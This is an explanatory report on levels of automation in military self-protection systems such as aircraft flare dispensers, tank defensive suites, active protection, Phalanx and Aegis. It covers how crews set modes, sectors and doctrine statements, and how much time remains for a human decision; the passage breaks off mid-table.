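# Choosing which responses to automate in military self-protection systems

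## What is a self-protection system, and what levels of automation can it have?

A self-protection system detects and counters attacks on the aircraft, vehicle, ship or missile battery that carries it. On aircraft and vehicles, people often call it a defensive aids suite. Its main parts are warning sensors, a processor that interprets their readings, and countermeasures such as flares, jammers or small interceptors. These systems vary widely in how much they do without a person. A system may show a symbol on a display and leave everything else to the pilot, or it may release flares before the pilot knows that anything is wrong.

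One suite can combine automatic and manual responses, because its designers and users choose a response for each threat condition and not for the equipment as a whole. A threat condition is a defined pattern of sensor readings, such as one indicating a missile launch or a radar lock, which means that a radar has stopped sweeping the sky and is following one target. The rule set, which is stored instructions that someone loads before a mission or changes during it, links each condition to a response. Whether a system is automatic therefore usually depends on the threat condition. For example, it may be automatic for missile launches and manual for radar locks.

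### From launch to result

Suppose a soldier fires a shoulder-launched, heat-seeking missile at a helicopter. In *Survival Skills*, a review of European helicopter protection, Scott (2023) ranks these missiles as the major risk to helicopters and their crews, because helicopters fly low and slowly and both states and armed groups can obtain the weapon. After the launch, the helicopter's self-protection system goes through five steps.

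The first is detection. Sensors around the airframe (four to six in one widely used German design) register the strong ultraviolet and infrared radiation from a rocket motor as a new bright point.

The processor then classifies each bright point by how it moves and how its brightness changes over time, because harmless things such as a welder's arc or a burning vehicle also appear as bright points. A missile on a collision course keeps a nearly constant bearing from the helicopter and grows brighter, while the bearing of a fire on the ground changes as the helicopter flies past. If the pattern fits a missile, the system declares one and gives its direction.

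The third step is choosing a response. A software controller ranks the threats if there are several and selects what to use against each. For flares, it sets which dispenser to use, how many cartridges to fire and at what intervals.

The next step is to execute the response. In one arrangement Scott describes, the launch alarm goes to a control unit, which starts the flare program and at the same time alerts the crew with a light and a sound. The pilot may also turn the aircraft.

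Last, a person or the system has to check the result. If the missile is still closing, the system can fire again. Checking is hard because an ultraviolet sensor has little left to follow once the missile's rocket motor burns out. If nothing hits the helicopter, the flares may have worked, the missile may have been going to miss anyway, or there may never have been a missile. The crew may not find out which, so it is difficult to learn from experience how often a system responds when there is no missile.

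Military writers call such a chain a "detect-to-engage" sequence, or kill chain, which Work (2021) describes in *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* as a series of actions that ends with an attack on the intended target. Work, a former US deputy secretary of defense, is writing about weapons in general, where the side that runs the sequence can often choose when to begin, whereas in self-protection the enemy determines when it begins.

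### Sensors and countermeasures

No single type of sensor detects every weapon. A heat-seeking missile emits no radar signal or laser beam, so only a missile warner, which detects radiation from the missile's motor, will register it. A radar warning receiver picks up hostile radar transmissions and compares them with a library of known types. A laser warner detects laser light striking the platform, which may come from a rangefinder, a designator that marks the target for a weapon, or the beam that a "beam rider" missile steers itself along. Some newer missile warners also detect tracer rounds and locate the source of the gunfire.

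These sensors' warnings mean different things, which matters for automation. A radar lock often comes before any launch and may not lead to one, so it leaves more time to respond but more doubt about what the other side intends. A missile warning means that a weapon is probably already in the air. Scott reports that makers are generally shifting from ultraviolet to infrared missile warners, which detect launches at longer range and so give more warning time.

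The sensors also have to provide the direction in which to point the countermeasures. Annulli, in *Defensive Electronic Attack*, lists three functions for the sensor set: warning, identification and designation, which roughly mean detecting an attack, determining what is attacking, and locating it. A flare dispenser can work with a fairly rough direction, but a directed infrared countermeasure, which aims a beam of infrared light into the missile's seeker to confuse it, needs a much more precise one. A platform whose sensors give only a rough direction therefore has fewer responses to choose from, however sophisticated its controller is.

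Flares and infrared beams are soft-kill countermeasures, which deceive, blind or jam a weapon without destroying it. A flare offers the seeker a hotter target than the engine. Chaff, a cloud of metal-coated fibres, deceives radar by returning a large false echo. Electronic jamming creates false radar targets or covers the real one with noise. Annulli explains that a jammer is meant to make the radar measure angle or distance wrongly, or to stop it from tracking at all, down to the "burn-through range", the distance at which the radar overcomes the jamming. If that distance is short enough, the enemy has too little time to fire, or the missile has too little time to find its target again. Armoured vehicles also fire smoke grenades to hide from a gunner's sight or a laser.

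Each of these works by disrupting a particular kind of guidance. Flares are useless against radar-guided missiles. They are also becoming less effective against the heat-seeking missiles they were designed to defeat. Scott notes that third-generation seekers resist ordinary flares better, which has pushed manufacturers towards multi-part decoys and forces towards infrared beams. A rule to dispense flares whenever a missile is launched can therefore become outdated as missiles improve. No decoy can divert an unguided rocket-propelled grenade in flight, because it has no guidance to disrupt.

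Hard kill physically destroys or damages the incoming weapon. Some armoured vehicles fire a small projectile or a directed blast at it from close range, while ships and missile batteries use guns and interceptor missiles. Hard kill does not depend on how the weapon finds its target, but it requires knowing precisely where the weapon is, and it puts fragments or explosives into the space around the platform. An interceptor launched by mistake is more dangerous to people nearby than a flare released by mistake, though burning flares can also cause harm.

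The same hardware can sometimes be used for both soft and hard kill. According to Scott, the Swedish company Saab was developing a helicopter dispenser that swivels in two directions, mainly to aim flares, but would also be accurate enough to shoot hard-kill cartridges at rocket-propelled grenades. It was awaiting trials in 2023. If one launcher can hold both kinds of cartridge, saying that "the dispenser is on automatic" does not fully describe what a crew has permitted.

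### Why automation became a question

Scott describes early helicopter equipment as a collection of separate devices. The crew read and interpreted the warnings, then flew a rehearsed manoeuvre or set off a countermeasure by hand. Large aircraft could carry a specialist for this work. The American B-52 bomber, for example, had an electronic warfare officer whose main task was to watch the receivers and run the jammers. The pilot of a single-seat fighter has to manage the defence while flying the aircraft.

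Threats became more varied, and the time to answer them stayed very short. According to Scott, modern software controllers coordinate sensors and countermeasures at "machine speed" because crews could no longer coordinate them all in real time.

This is a strong argument for automatic calculation but a weaker one for automatic release. A controller can compute the best flare program in a fraction of a second and still wait for the pilot to press the release button. Whether it should wait depends on how long the pilot takes and on the consequences of a wrong release, neither of which is determined by the computer's speed. Any discussion of automation therefore has to separate working out a response from permission to make it.

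### Automation at each stage

The standard way of separating a system's functions comes from general research on automation. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) proposed a framework for deciding which functions to automate, and how far. It has four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and acting. Each stage can have its own degree of automation, from fully manual to fully automatic.

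The stages fit the helicopter example closely. Detection is acquisition, classification is analysis, choosing a flare program is decision, and dispensing the flares is action. Checking the result starts the cycle again with new information.

Four levels of automation, one each for acquiring information, analysing it, deciding and acting, describe a self-protection system much better than one overall grade. For example, a helicopter's missile warner may detect and classify launches by itself, while the pilot must press a button to release flares. Acquisition and analysis are then highly automatic, the pilot makes the decision, and the action is largely automatic because one press releases a timed series of flares that no human could match by hand. In another case, a door gunner sees a smoke trail that the sensors have missed and hits the dispense switch, and the controller picks the program.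 Here a person acquires and analyses the information, while the machine makes part of the decision.

Military systems have long automated some steps more than others. In the American air-defence network SAGE, which dates from the late 1950s, computers combined the readings of many radars into tracks and highlighted which defences could reach each target. Human operators then ordered the attack. According to Work, SAGE could later send updates to the weapons with no person in between, so automation spread along the chain in stages.

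When a system asks for approval, the machine has already completed two stages before the human decides. A pilot who sees "missile, left rear" and a request to dispense will rarely have time to look in that direction and form an independent opinion. The pilot can consider things the sensors do not measure, such as a friendly unit firing rockets nearby. But on whether there is a missile, the pilot is mostly agreeing or disagreeing with a classification without seeing the evidence for it. Parasuraman and colleagues make the broader point that automation changes human activity rather than simply taking it over. Here, it changes the pilot's job from finding the threat to judging a report of one.

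### The four levels

Four levels of automation are enough for most purposes to describe how much authority the system has over the response. The simplest way to tell them apart is to ask what happens if the operator does nothing.

| Level | What the system does when a threat condition occurs | If the operator does nothing | Nearest points on the ten-point scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notify only | Reports the threat; the operator chooses and carries out any response | No response | 1 to 3 |
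| Prepare and ask | Selects a response and waits for approval | No response | 5 |
| Act unless stopped | Responds by itself while an operator watches and can stop it | The response goes ahead | 6 |
| Act unattended | Responds by itself, and nobody is able, or has time, to stop the individual response | The response goes ahead | 7 to 10 |

Other writers use different names for these levels. "Prepare and ask" is also called "management by consent" or "human-in-the-loop" control. In Work's description, the system performs a task and then waits for a person to act before it continues. "Act unless stopped" is also called "management by exception" or "human-on-the-loop" control. The system can sense, decide and act alone, while a person supervises and can abort. Work puts the automatic modes of the large American air-defence systems in this group. "Act unattended" is what people usually mean by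 full automation.

Most such lists derive from the ten-point scale in the last column. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) introduced it for remotely controlled underwater vehicles that find and handle objects on the seabed. In Parasuraman and colleagues' later wording, the computer offers no help at point 1, a full set of options at 2, a short list at 3 and a single suggestion at 4. At 5 it carries out its suggestion if the human approves. At 6 it acts unless the human vetoes the action within a limited time. From 7 upwards it acts first, and the points differ only in whether it informs the human afterwards: always at 7, on request at 8, if it decides to at 9, and never at 10.

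The scale does not fit the four levels exactly. Point 4, where the machine recommends one response and the person carries it out by hand, falls between notify only and prepare and ask. Four of the scale's ten points also concern reporting after the fact, which may be reasonable for a vehicle on the seabed, whose operator has to plan the next move. For a helicopter under fire, these distinctions matter much less than the one between points 5 and 6. Up to point 5, the system does not respond if the operator is too busy, confused or wounded to answer, while from point 6 it responds anyway, whether or not the operator wants it to.

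Whether a system acts unless stopped or acts unattended depends on time as well as design, so the presence of a supervisor does not by itself make a response supervised. In the arrangement described earlier, the control unit starts the flares and alerts the crew at the same moment. The two crew members may well have a switch that stops the program, but they cannot veto the first flare because they get no warning before it. For that flare, the system acts unattended. If the program lasts several seconds, the crew may be able to stop the rest of it, so for the later flares the system acts unless stopped.

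Some researchers object to using a single scale, because it suggests that every step towards more automation reduces human control and that full automation is the goal. Sheridan himself remarked in 2000 that people had taken the published levels more seriously than expected. The objection is strong against grading a complete system with one number, but weaker when the level describes one response to one threat condition, because it is then clear who can start or stop that response. People still have some control at the upper levels, though they exercise much of it earlier, when they write the rule set, load it and switch the system on. If the stored data are wrong or out of date, an automatic response will repeat the error.

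### False alarms and missed threats

Every level except the fully manual one relies on the sensors being right. Sensors can report a threat that does not exist (a false alarm) or fail to report a real one (a missed threat). For a given sensor, reducing one type of error increases the other.

The reason is that the processor has to draw a line somewhere. Imagine that it gives every bright point a score for how much it resembles a missile, and reports a threat when the score is above a threshold *t*. Harmless sources mostly score low and missiles mostly score high, but the two groups overlap: a distant missile seen through haze may score lower than a nearby fire. If the scores of both groups follow a bell curve with a spread (standard deviation) of 1, centred on 0 for harmless sources and on *d* for missiles, then

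probability of a false alarm from a harmless source = 1 − Φ(*t*)

probability of missing a missile = Φ(*t* − *d*)

where Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *x*. Lowering *t* makes the first probability larger and the second smaller.

Changing the threshold reduces one kind of error only by increasing the other. In an invented example where *d* is 3 and the threshold is 2, the system gives false alarms for about 23 of every 1,000 harmless sources and misses about 159 of every 1,000 missiles. Lowering the threshold to 1 reduces the missed missiles to about 23 per 1,000 but raises the false alarms to about 159 per 1,000.

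Only a larger *d*, meaning a sensor that separates missiles from other things more clearly, can do that. If *d* rises to 4 and the threshold stays at 2, both errors fall to about 23 in 1,000. Makers are offering a larger *d* when they advertise finer resolution or better signal processing. The German firm Hensoldt, for instance, claims that its ultraviolet warner declares real threats at a very high rate and virtually eliminates false alarms. Scott attributes the claim to the company and gives no rates. A buyer needs both rates, measured at the same threshold, to tell how good the sensor is. Watching the bright point for longer also raises *d*, because a missile's track becomes more distinctive as it approaches, but this uses up time that the response needs.

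Some errors are neither false alarms nor missed threats. The system may detect a real missile but misidentify its type and release the wrong decoy. Or it may correctly report a launch against another helicopter in the formation and release its own flares in response. A system with few false alarms and missed threats could still have either problem.

The threshold and the level of automation are separate settings, and one sensor can serve several levels at once. In the example with *d* at 3, a designer could have the system notify the crew of everything that scores above 1 but release flares automatically only above 2. Of 1,000 missiles, the system would then release flares against about 841, leave about 136 to the crew's judgement, and fail to report 23. Of 1,000 harmless sources, 23 would set off flares and about 136 would only produce a warning, which the crew would have to check and dismiss.

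## How do existing systems let crews choose what is automatic?

A crew in combat controls automation through a panel of switches, a display and sometimes a menu, not by setting a detection threshold or picking a level of automation by name. These controls determine how finely the crew can separate the responses it hands over from those it keeps. *ADST Operators/Users Manual for the BDS-D VIDS-equipped M1* (Marraccini, 1993) provides an unusually detailed public example. It describes, key by key, the modes of a Vehicle Integrated Defense System (VIDS) that the American defence contractor Loral added to an M1 tank simulator in the early 1990s. Because this VIDS was simulator software, the manual is good evidence of how designers meant a tank commander to divide the work with the machine, but no evidence of how well real equipment would have performed.

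### One tank, three modes

VIDS simulates two sensors (a laser warner and a missile warner) and three kinds of response. It can fire smoke grenades, switch on a jammer that disrupts a missile's guidance, or turn the turret towards the attacker so that the gunner can shoot back, which Marraccini calls counterfire. The rule set ranks four threat conditions and lists the responses to try against each.

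| Priority | Threat condition | Responses, in the order the software tries them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Laser rangefinder (gun round) | Visual smoke, infrared smoke, counterfire |
| 2 | Laser designator (guided missile) | Infrared smoke, visual smoke, counterfire |
| 3 | Laser beam rider (guided missile) | Infrared smoke, visual smoke, counterfire |
| 4 | Missile launch with no laser | Jammer, visual smoke, infrared smoke, counterfire |

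If the tank has run out of the preferred response, the software uses the next one. It ranks a rangefinder above a missile launch, although a rangefinder means only that an enemy may be about to fire. Marraccini does not explain this ranking. One likely reason is that smoke has to be in place before an enemy gun fires, because nothing in this suite can deflect a tank round in flight.

All three modes use the same table but differ in who starts the response. Suppose an enemy to the tank's left launches a missile without using a laser while the gunner is aiming at a vehicle straight ahead.

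In manual mode, the mode the tank starts in, a tone sounds in the crew's headsets for three seconds and a diamond marked "A", for anti-tank guided missile, appears on the commander's display in the direction of the launch. The display also shows a recommended response, the one the software would have chosen in the other modes. Nothing else happens automatically, so to jam the missile the crew has to turn the turret towards it and press the jam key. Because it includes a recommendation, manual mode offers a little more than notify only and matches point 4 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale.

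In semi-automatic mode, the commander presses a palm switch on the control handle. The software then selects the jammer, swings the gun towards the missile and jams for three seconds, or for as long as the commander keeps the switch pressed. In automatic mode, the software does all this immediately and ignores the palm switch.

Semi-automatic mode mostly works as prepare and ask, because nothing happens if the commander does nothing. But holding a palm switch gives permission for as long as the grip lasts, whereas pressing a button marked "approve" would permit a single response. When the software has dealt with one threat, it goes on to the next. A commander who gripped the switch before any threat appeared would in effect have put the tank into automatic mode, except that letting go would stop it. The commander also doesn't have to know which response the software has chosen. Marraccini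 mentions that the colour of the smoke (brown for visual, black for infrared) indicates which grenade the software used, but the commander can see this only after the grenade has gone off.

Automatic mode can disrupt the gunner's aim even when the alarm is real. To aim the jammer, and sometimes to place the smoke, the software turns the turret away from the gunner's target and does not turn it back afterwards. In the example, the tank responds correctly to a real missile but loses its shot at the vehicle ahead. If that vehicle was about to fire, the crew might have preferred to shoot first and risk being hit by the missile. The turret also turns in semi-automatic mode, but the commander can ask the gunner, or wait a second, before pressing the switch.

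Even in automatic mode, VIDS never fires the main gun. Automatic counterfire turns the turret to point the gun at a threat, then the gunner makes the final correction and decides whether to shoot. After a kill, the commander has to delete the threat's symbol by hand before automatic counterfire will turn to the next threat, so a person also checks the result.

Crews have a harder time checking whether the jammer worked. Marraccini notes that the system gives no direct feedback, so they have to watch for the missile veering off. He puts the jammer's effectiveness at about 98% once the missile warner has detected a launch. That is the manual's figure for a simulated device, and he cites no trial for it, so it should not be applied to real jammers.

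### Permission that depends on direction

The commander of a VIDS tank can also draw sectors on the display. The alert sector sets which directions the sensors cover. The countermeasure sector sets where smoke will go. Covering each 15 degrees takes one grenade, so the default 60-degree sector uses four of the tank's 64 grenades. In a safety sector, VIDS will not use countermeasures.

A safety sector lets one tank run at two levels of automation at once. If infantry were walking on the tank's right, the commander could leave the system on automatic and mark the right side as a safety sector. A missile from the front would then trigger smoke without further permission. If the most urgent threat came from the right, the commander would see "THREAT IN SAFE" and have to decide how to respond.

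A sector can also end up covering the wrong area as the tank moves. The countermeasure sector follows the turret. The top of the display always represents the front of the hull. If the safety sector is fixed to the hull, it will no longer cover the infantry once the driver turns. Marraccini describes no correction for this. The commander would have to remember to redraw the sector, probably while busy with other tasks.

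Crews can withdraw permission altogether with either of two keys. The "main" key returns the system to manual mode and keeps the sectors. Turning the system off and on with the power key also returns it to manual mode, but resets every sector to its default. A crew that restarted VIDS to clear a fault would therefore have to redraw its safety sector before returning to automatic.

Each of the four threat conditions has its own list of responses, but the commander cannot set a separate mode for each condition, which significantly limits the choice of what to automate. The commander can make smoke and jamming automatic without including counterfire, or the reverse, but cannot make smoke automatic for a laser designator and manual for a rangefinder.

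### The same label on different aircraft

The AN/ALE-47 is a flare and chaff dispenser used on many types of aeroplane and helicopter, and its mode switch has much the same labels as the one in the tank simulator. *AN/ALE-47 CMDS*, a 2012 brochure from the prime contractor, Symetrics Industries, reports more than 30 user countries and defines the modes. In manual operation, the aircrew decides that it needs countermeasures, picks a stored program and releases it. In semi-automatic operation, the dispenser analyses the threat data and selects the type and number of cartridges, the pattern and the timing, but the aircrew must consent to the release. In fully automatic operation, the dispenser makes the same selections and releases the cartridges without waiting for consent. Manual operation corresponds closely to notify only, semi-automatic to prepare and ask, and fully automatic to the two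 levels at which the system responds by itself.

On the US Army's CH-47 Chinook transport helicopter, the same switch worked differently. *TM 1-1520-240-10*, the helicopter's operating manual, defines the SEMI and AUTO positions in identical words. In both, the crew can release flares by hand, and the dispenser also releases them automatically when the missile warner detects a threat. This is because, according to a note on flight operations in the same manual, the "current programming" permits automatic release in SEMI as long as the missile warner's own switch is on. The Army's maintenance manual, *TM 55-1520-240-23-10*, likewise lists both modes as "operator/sensor activated".

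A pilot who had learned the contractor's definitions could therefore select SEMI on a Chinook expecting a request for approval, and the system would release flares without asking. Somebody had removed the prepare-and-ask setting in software but left its label on the switch, so the crew could only have the flares released automatically or fire them by hand. This makes the number of modes on a control panel poor evidence of how much choice a crew has.

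The dispenser's panel offers finer control through separate switches that admit or block inputs from a radar warning receiver, a missile warner and a jammer. On the Chinook only the missile warner's switch has any effect, but BAE Systems' product page, *ALE-47 Airborne Countermeasures Dispenser System*, lists both radar and missile warners as inputs that the dispenser uses to choose a response. On an aircraft with both connected, a pilot could let missile warnings release flares and stop radar warnings from releasing anything. This is close to setting a separate level of automation for each threat condition, but the switches work by sensor. The radar switch would treat a radar lock and a radar already guiding a missile alike, unless someone had programmed the mission data file, the user-programmable part of the software that stores the dispenser's rule set, to distinguish them.

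Other switches block individual kinds of cartridge. For take-off and landing, the Army advises crews to turn the mode switch to off or standby, and they can add a safety pin in the rear cabin. The likely reason is that, according to the same manual, any of these cartridges can cause injury and serious damage.

On the Chinook, the crew's manual release controls still work in AUTO. Both pilots have a release button on the control stick, and there are four hand-held switches in the cabin. The crew can use these to respond to threats the warner misses, but they don't help with false alarms. The panel has no button that refuses a single automatic release and leaves the next one automatic, so a pilot who distrusts the warner has to block automatic release altogether. BAE Systems claims that the automatic mode "maximizes protection". This is plausible if it refers to reaction time, but the company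 gives no figures.

### Active protection systems and the Phalanx gun

Hard-kill systems on armoured vehicles give their crews a much coarser choice. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's *Mapping the development of autonomy in weapon systems* (2017) identified 17 models of these systems, which their makers call active protection systems. It found that all 17 could detect, identify, track and select incoming projectiles without a person, because a rocket's flight is too short for anyone to approve the response. One of them is the Israeli system Trophy, which the Israeli army used on its Merkava tanks in Gaza in 2014.

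The crew of such a vehicle can override the system or shut it down, but cannot realistically veto a single interception, so each interception is at the "act unattended" level. The crew does decide when to have the system on. Interceptors can injure soldiers on foot nearby, so the crew may switch the system off when infantry gather around the vehicle and on again when they leave. SIPRI found little public information about the rules armies apply to this decision.

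According to published accounts that SIPRI cites, Trophy shuts down on an unmanned vehicle if it loses contact with the remote operator. Even with a perfect connection, the operator could not stop an individual interception, but could end the system's permission to intercept automatically. Whoever designed the rule evidently thought that such a system should not be left running when nobody can do that. As a result, a failed or jammed radio also leaves the vehicle undefended.

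The Phalanx is a radar-guided gun that ships carry as a last defence against missiles. Its control system checks whether an object is coming closer, whether its predicted path leads to the ship, and how fast it is moving. It engages only objects that are heading for the ship at a speed between two limits. The crew can adjust these limits, which lets them choose indirectly which types of threat the gun engages. Raising the lower limit should exclude more light aircraft and helicopters, but it would also exclude a slow attack drone. Speed and path matter more for guns like the Phalanx than for longer-range systems because, as SIPRI notes, few of these guns have identification friend or foe (IFF).

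It is less clear how closely people supervise the gun. SIPRI describes an on-the-loop mode for air defences in general, in which the operator can always abort, and assumes that guns used as a last line of defence normally run in this mode. Watts, in *Written Evidence (AIW0014)*, told a UK Parliament committee that in automatic mode the Royal Navy's Phalanx can detect, track and engage missiles "without immediate human supervision". Both accounts may be accurate, since a missile can arrive too fast for a watching sailor to judge it.

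### Conditions that a crew writes in advance

Aegis, which connects a warship's radar to its missiles and other weapons, lets crews choose what is automatic in much finer detail. *Comparison of Combat System Architectures for Future Surface Combatants* (Young, 1992) traces the system to the late 1960s, when the US Navy was looking for a defence against a more severe threat from anti-ship missiles. SIPRI reports that crews reserve its full automatic mode for self-defence against anti-ship cruise missiles.

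Users choose to limit what Aegis does automatically, although the equipment could do more. In a 2021 interview with The War Zone, *Everything You Ever Wanted To Know About The Navy's Ever-Evolving Aegis Combat*, Rich Calabrese, a director at Aegis's maker, Lockheed Martin, said that the system could in theory have run fully autonomously from the beginning, and that how far it does so depends on how much the crew trusts it. He called the supervised form, in which the system acts unless stopped, "command by negation". He thought that operators would have to rely on automation more and more, a view that suits Lockheed Martin's interests as the maker.

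People have a larger role in the Navy's own description. In *The shield of the fleet* (2025), Watermolen writes that operators select a weapon, and the system then calculates the timing, intercept point and firing parameters. She adds that Aegis automates critical tasks when speed is essential. Both accounts can be true if the same ship treats different contacts differently, and Aegis crews can set the system to do this.

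They do it with doctrine statements, conditional instructions that the crew writes before an engagement. A statement lists properties that a radar track may have and assigns an action to any track that has them all. Navies do not publish the statements their ships use, so here is an invented one:

*If a track is within 20 kilometres of the ship, and below 100 metres, and faster than 250 metres per second, and on a course that passes close to the ship, and has sent no friendly IFF reply, then engage it automatically.*

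The height and speed limits exclude airliners in normal flight, and the IFF condition excludes friendly aircraft whose equipment is working. The distance limit leaves more remote contacts to the crew, who could cover them with a second statement that only recommends a weapon. However, a missile flying at 240 metres per second or diving on the ship from high altitude would not match the first statement. A friendly jet returning low and fast with a broken transponder would match it completely. The officer who writes the statement has to think of such cases beforehand, because the software checks only the listed conditions.

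Writing good statements therefore takes fairly detailed knowledge of the equipment. *MIL-DTL-24784/3B (SH)*, a US Navy specification for the manuals of ships' combat systems, requires the manuals to describe what a system can and cannot do in manual, semi-automatic and automatic operation for each of the ship's main missions, and how far damage or a difficult environment reduces these capabilities. One stated purpose is to help supervisors develop the ship's doctrine. For example, an officer who did not know that the radar performs worse close to a coast could write a statement that was sensible in the open ocean but dangerous near a port.

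The changes that Watermolen describes in 2025 make this knowledge harder to keep current. Machine learning now speeds up the processing of radar signals and filters out more background noise, which helps find small drones. She reports no new mode and no change in who authorises an engagement. But a crew's statements apply to the tracks the radar supplies, so if new processing turns faint echoes into tracks, an unedited statement may match more objects than it did before.

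### Five controls that recur

These systems protect very different things, but the means of limiting their automatic responses are much alike.

| Control | What a person settles with it | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Mode switch | Whether responses wait for a person | Manual, semi-automatic and automatic in VIDS and on the ALE-47 |
| Setting by threat type | Which threats can trigger a response | Sensor switches on the ALE-47, speed limits on Phalanx, doctrine statements on Aegis |
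| Geographic sector | Where the system may respond | VIDS safety sector, engagement zones in air defence |
| Arming switch | Whether the countermeasure can work at all | "Armed" and "safe" in VIDS, safety pin on the Chinook |
| Hold-fire command | Whether a response now starting or under way continues | Releasing the VIDS palm switch, an operator's abort on Phalanx or Aegis |

An automatic response requires every relevant control to permit it. On the Chinook, AUTO releases nothing automatically if the missile warner's switch is off. VIDS launches no grenades in any mode while its display reads "CM SAFE". This is sensible protection against accidents, but a crew may believe it has an automatic defence when one forgotten switch has disabled it. Both panels show the state of these switches, but a crew member has to check them.

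SIPRI reports that air-defence crews generally receive the flight paths of civilian and friendly aircraft during an operation and use them to set zones where it is safe to fire. These zones are fixed on the map and do not turn with the ship or launcher, which avoids the problem with sectors drawn relative to a tank's hull. For ground vehicles, *Commander's decision aid for combat ground vehicle integrated defensive aid suites* (Yannone and Partin, 2006) is a patent for a design with "exclusion zones" meant to reduce the danger to friendly forces. The design would also take account of a list of the crew's preferred countermeasures. The patent is not evidence that any army fielded it.

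Yannone and Partin allow for two kinds of exclusion. The system can ignore sensor reports from a sector, or it can accept the reports but apply no countermeasures to what it finds there. The second is much safer for the crew. If a friendly platoon is on the left and the system ignores all reports from that side, an enemy who gets in among the platoon can fire without triggering a warning. If the system only withholds countermeasures, the left side drops to notify only, as in the VIDS safety sector. Ignoring reports makes sense mainly where a sector produces so many false alarms that the crew would stop paying attention to any of them.

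A hold-fire command is the only one of the five that a person can use after seeing the particular threat. It therefore works only if the person has time to give it, and for an active protection system it comes too late to have any effect.

### Judgement before the event

With the other four controls, a person makes the judgement beforehand. A commander who marks the right side of a tank as safe has made a decision about the use of force, and so has an officer who writes a doctrine statement. A contributor to War on the Rocks, an online defence magazine, used Aegis to argue that human judgement does not require a person to press a button at the last stage. *Meaningful human command* (2023) goes further and proposes "advance control directives", through which people would command an autonomous system before they deploy it.

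This seems partly right. People who set conditions in advance have time, colleagues to consult, and manuals and charts, while an operator with a few seconds has none of these. But the officer who writes a statement judges a class of cases described by a few measurable properties, whereas the operator judges a particular aircraft at the time. If an airline changes a route after a crew has set its zones, the system can fire at the wrong aircraft even if nobody judged badly. Updating the zones during the operation reduces that risk but doesn't remove it.

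For this reason, some think advance judgement is not enough. According to *Meaningful human command*, the International Committee of the Red Cross holds that people must also supervise autonomous weapons effectively and be able to intervene and deactivate them in time. Trophy and similar systems meet the last requirement only in that a crew can shut them down between attacks. The disagreement also concerns current weapons. Drone Wars UK's *Meaning-less human control* (2021) criticises the debate for concentrating on future "killer robots" when widely used weapons already have autonomous features in their critical functions. Watts and Bode (2021) list such features for 28 air-defence systems in *Automation and Autonomy in Air Defence Systems Catalogue (v.1)*.

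Earlier judgement also counts for less if the person did not know what the setting would do. A Chinook pilot who chose SEMI believing it would wait for approval has not decided to allow automatic flares, even though that setting allows them. Other people's decisions shape the response too. Whoever programmed the mission data file made SEMI behave like AUTO. The Army prescribed a mixture of three types of flare for dangerous areas, and only the unit commander may authorise a different one. After a harmful release, an investigator would have to ask what each person had known and intended, and some of their decisions could be months old.

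## How much time is there for a human decision?

A person can approve or refuse a particular response only between the warning and the moment when the response has to begin. This interval is the decision window. For a weapon approaching at a steady speed,

decision window = *R* / *v* − *t*₁ − *t*₂

where *R* is the distance at which the sensors can first register the weapon, *v* is the speed at which it closes that distance, *t*₁ is the time the system takes to detect and classify it, and *t*₂ is how long before impact the response has to start. If the result is negative, even an automatic response comes too late.

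*t*₂ is easy to underestimate because a countermeasure needs time to work after it starts. In *Pre-emptive Infrared Countermeasures*, Jackman (2011) simulated shoulder-fired missiles attacking a jet and a transport aircraft. He explains that a flare usually has to reach full brightness in under a second, before it leaves the seeker's field of view, and then burn for about four seconds so that the seeker doesn't find the aircraft again. An interceptor has to reach the incoming missile far enough away that the debris misses the ship.

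For armoured vehicles, analysts often express the same limit as a distance. *Hardkill APS overview* (2017), a post on the armoured-vehicle blog Below the Turret Ring, defines the minimum defeat distance as the shortest distance from which an attacker can fire and still leave the system time to react. It is roughly the projectile's speed multiplied by the system's reaction time. Against a grenade flying at 300 metres per second, a system that needs 0.2 seconds to react has a minimum defeat distance of 60 metres. Adding a person who takes one second to approve the response would raise it to 360 metres, leaving the vehicle without active protection against grenades fired from any closer.

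### Four attacks

A rocket-propelled grenade fired from 100 metres away arrives in about 0.3 seconds, if its average speed is 300 metres per second. This fits the "fraction of a second" that vehicle defences often have, according to The War Zone's *German firm says it has a safer way for tanks to blast*.

A shoulder-fired missile travelling at 600 metres per second takes about 5 seconds to reach an aircraft 3 kilometres away. Aviation Today's *Countering MANPADS* (2012) reports that these missiles, known as man-portable air-defence systems (MANPADS), can reach Mach 2, about 680 metres per second, in 5 seconds. At a steady acceleration, such a missile would need nearly 7 seconds to cover 3 kilometres, but in Jackman's model the motor brings it to top speed about a second after launch. Launch distance has a larger effect than acceleration, since Jackman's launch positions range from 1 to 5.5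 kilometres, giving flight times from under 2 seconds to about 9. A jet flying straight away from the missile at 200 metres per second would extend the 5 seconds to 7.5, and one flying towards it at that speed would have less than 4.

The curve of the Earth hides a sea-skimming missile from a ship's radar until the missile crosses the radar horizon. With heights in metres and the usual bending of radar waves in the atmosphere,

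horizon distance in kilometres ≈ 4.12 × (√radar height + √missile height)

RF Essentials' *Radar Horizon Calculation for Low-Altitude Detection* gives a radar horizon of 31.8 kilometres for a radar 30 metres up and a missile at 5 metres. With the radar at 20 metres, the horizon for the same missile is about 28 kilometres. A subsonic missile at 300 metres per second covers 28 kilometres in about 93 seconds, and a supersonic one at 850 metres per second takes about 33 seconds. Defencyclopedia's blog post *How to shoot down anti ship missiles part 2 detection using radars* (2014) gives similar reaction times of 60 to 120 seconds for subsonic missiles and 20 to 40 seconds for supersonic ones.

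These times are close to the best case for a ship's own radar. Reflections from nearby land and the small radar echoes of newer missiles shorten the detection range, according to Ousborne's *Ship Self-Defense Against Air Threats*, a 1993 article from a laboratory that was helping the US Navy plan its defences. Detection at 14 kilometres would halve both times.

A long-range surface-to-air missile averaging 1,000 metres per second takes about 60 seconds to reach an aircraft 60 kilometres away. All of that time is available only if the aircraft's sensors detect the launch. If the first warning comes when the missile is 20 kilometres away, about 20 seconds remain.

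The table subtracts the system's delays from these flight times. A dagger marks an assumed value.

| Attack | First detected at | Closing speed | Flight time | System delays (*t*₁ + *t*₂) | Decision window |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rocket-propelled grenade on a vehicle | 100 m† | 300 m/s† | 0.3 s | 0.2 s† | 0.1 s |
| Shoulder-fired missile on a helicopter | 3 km† | 600 m/s | 5 s | 2 to 5 s | 0 to 3 s |
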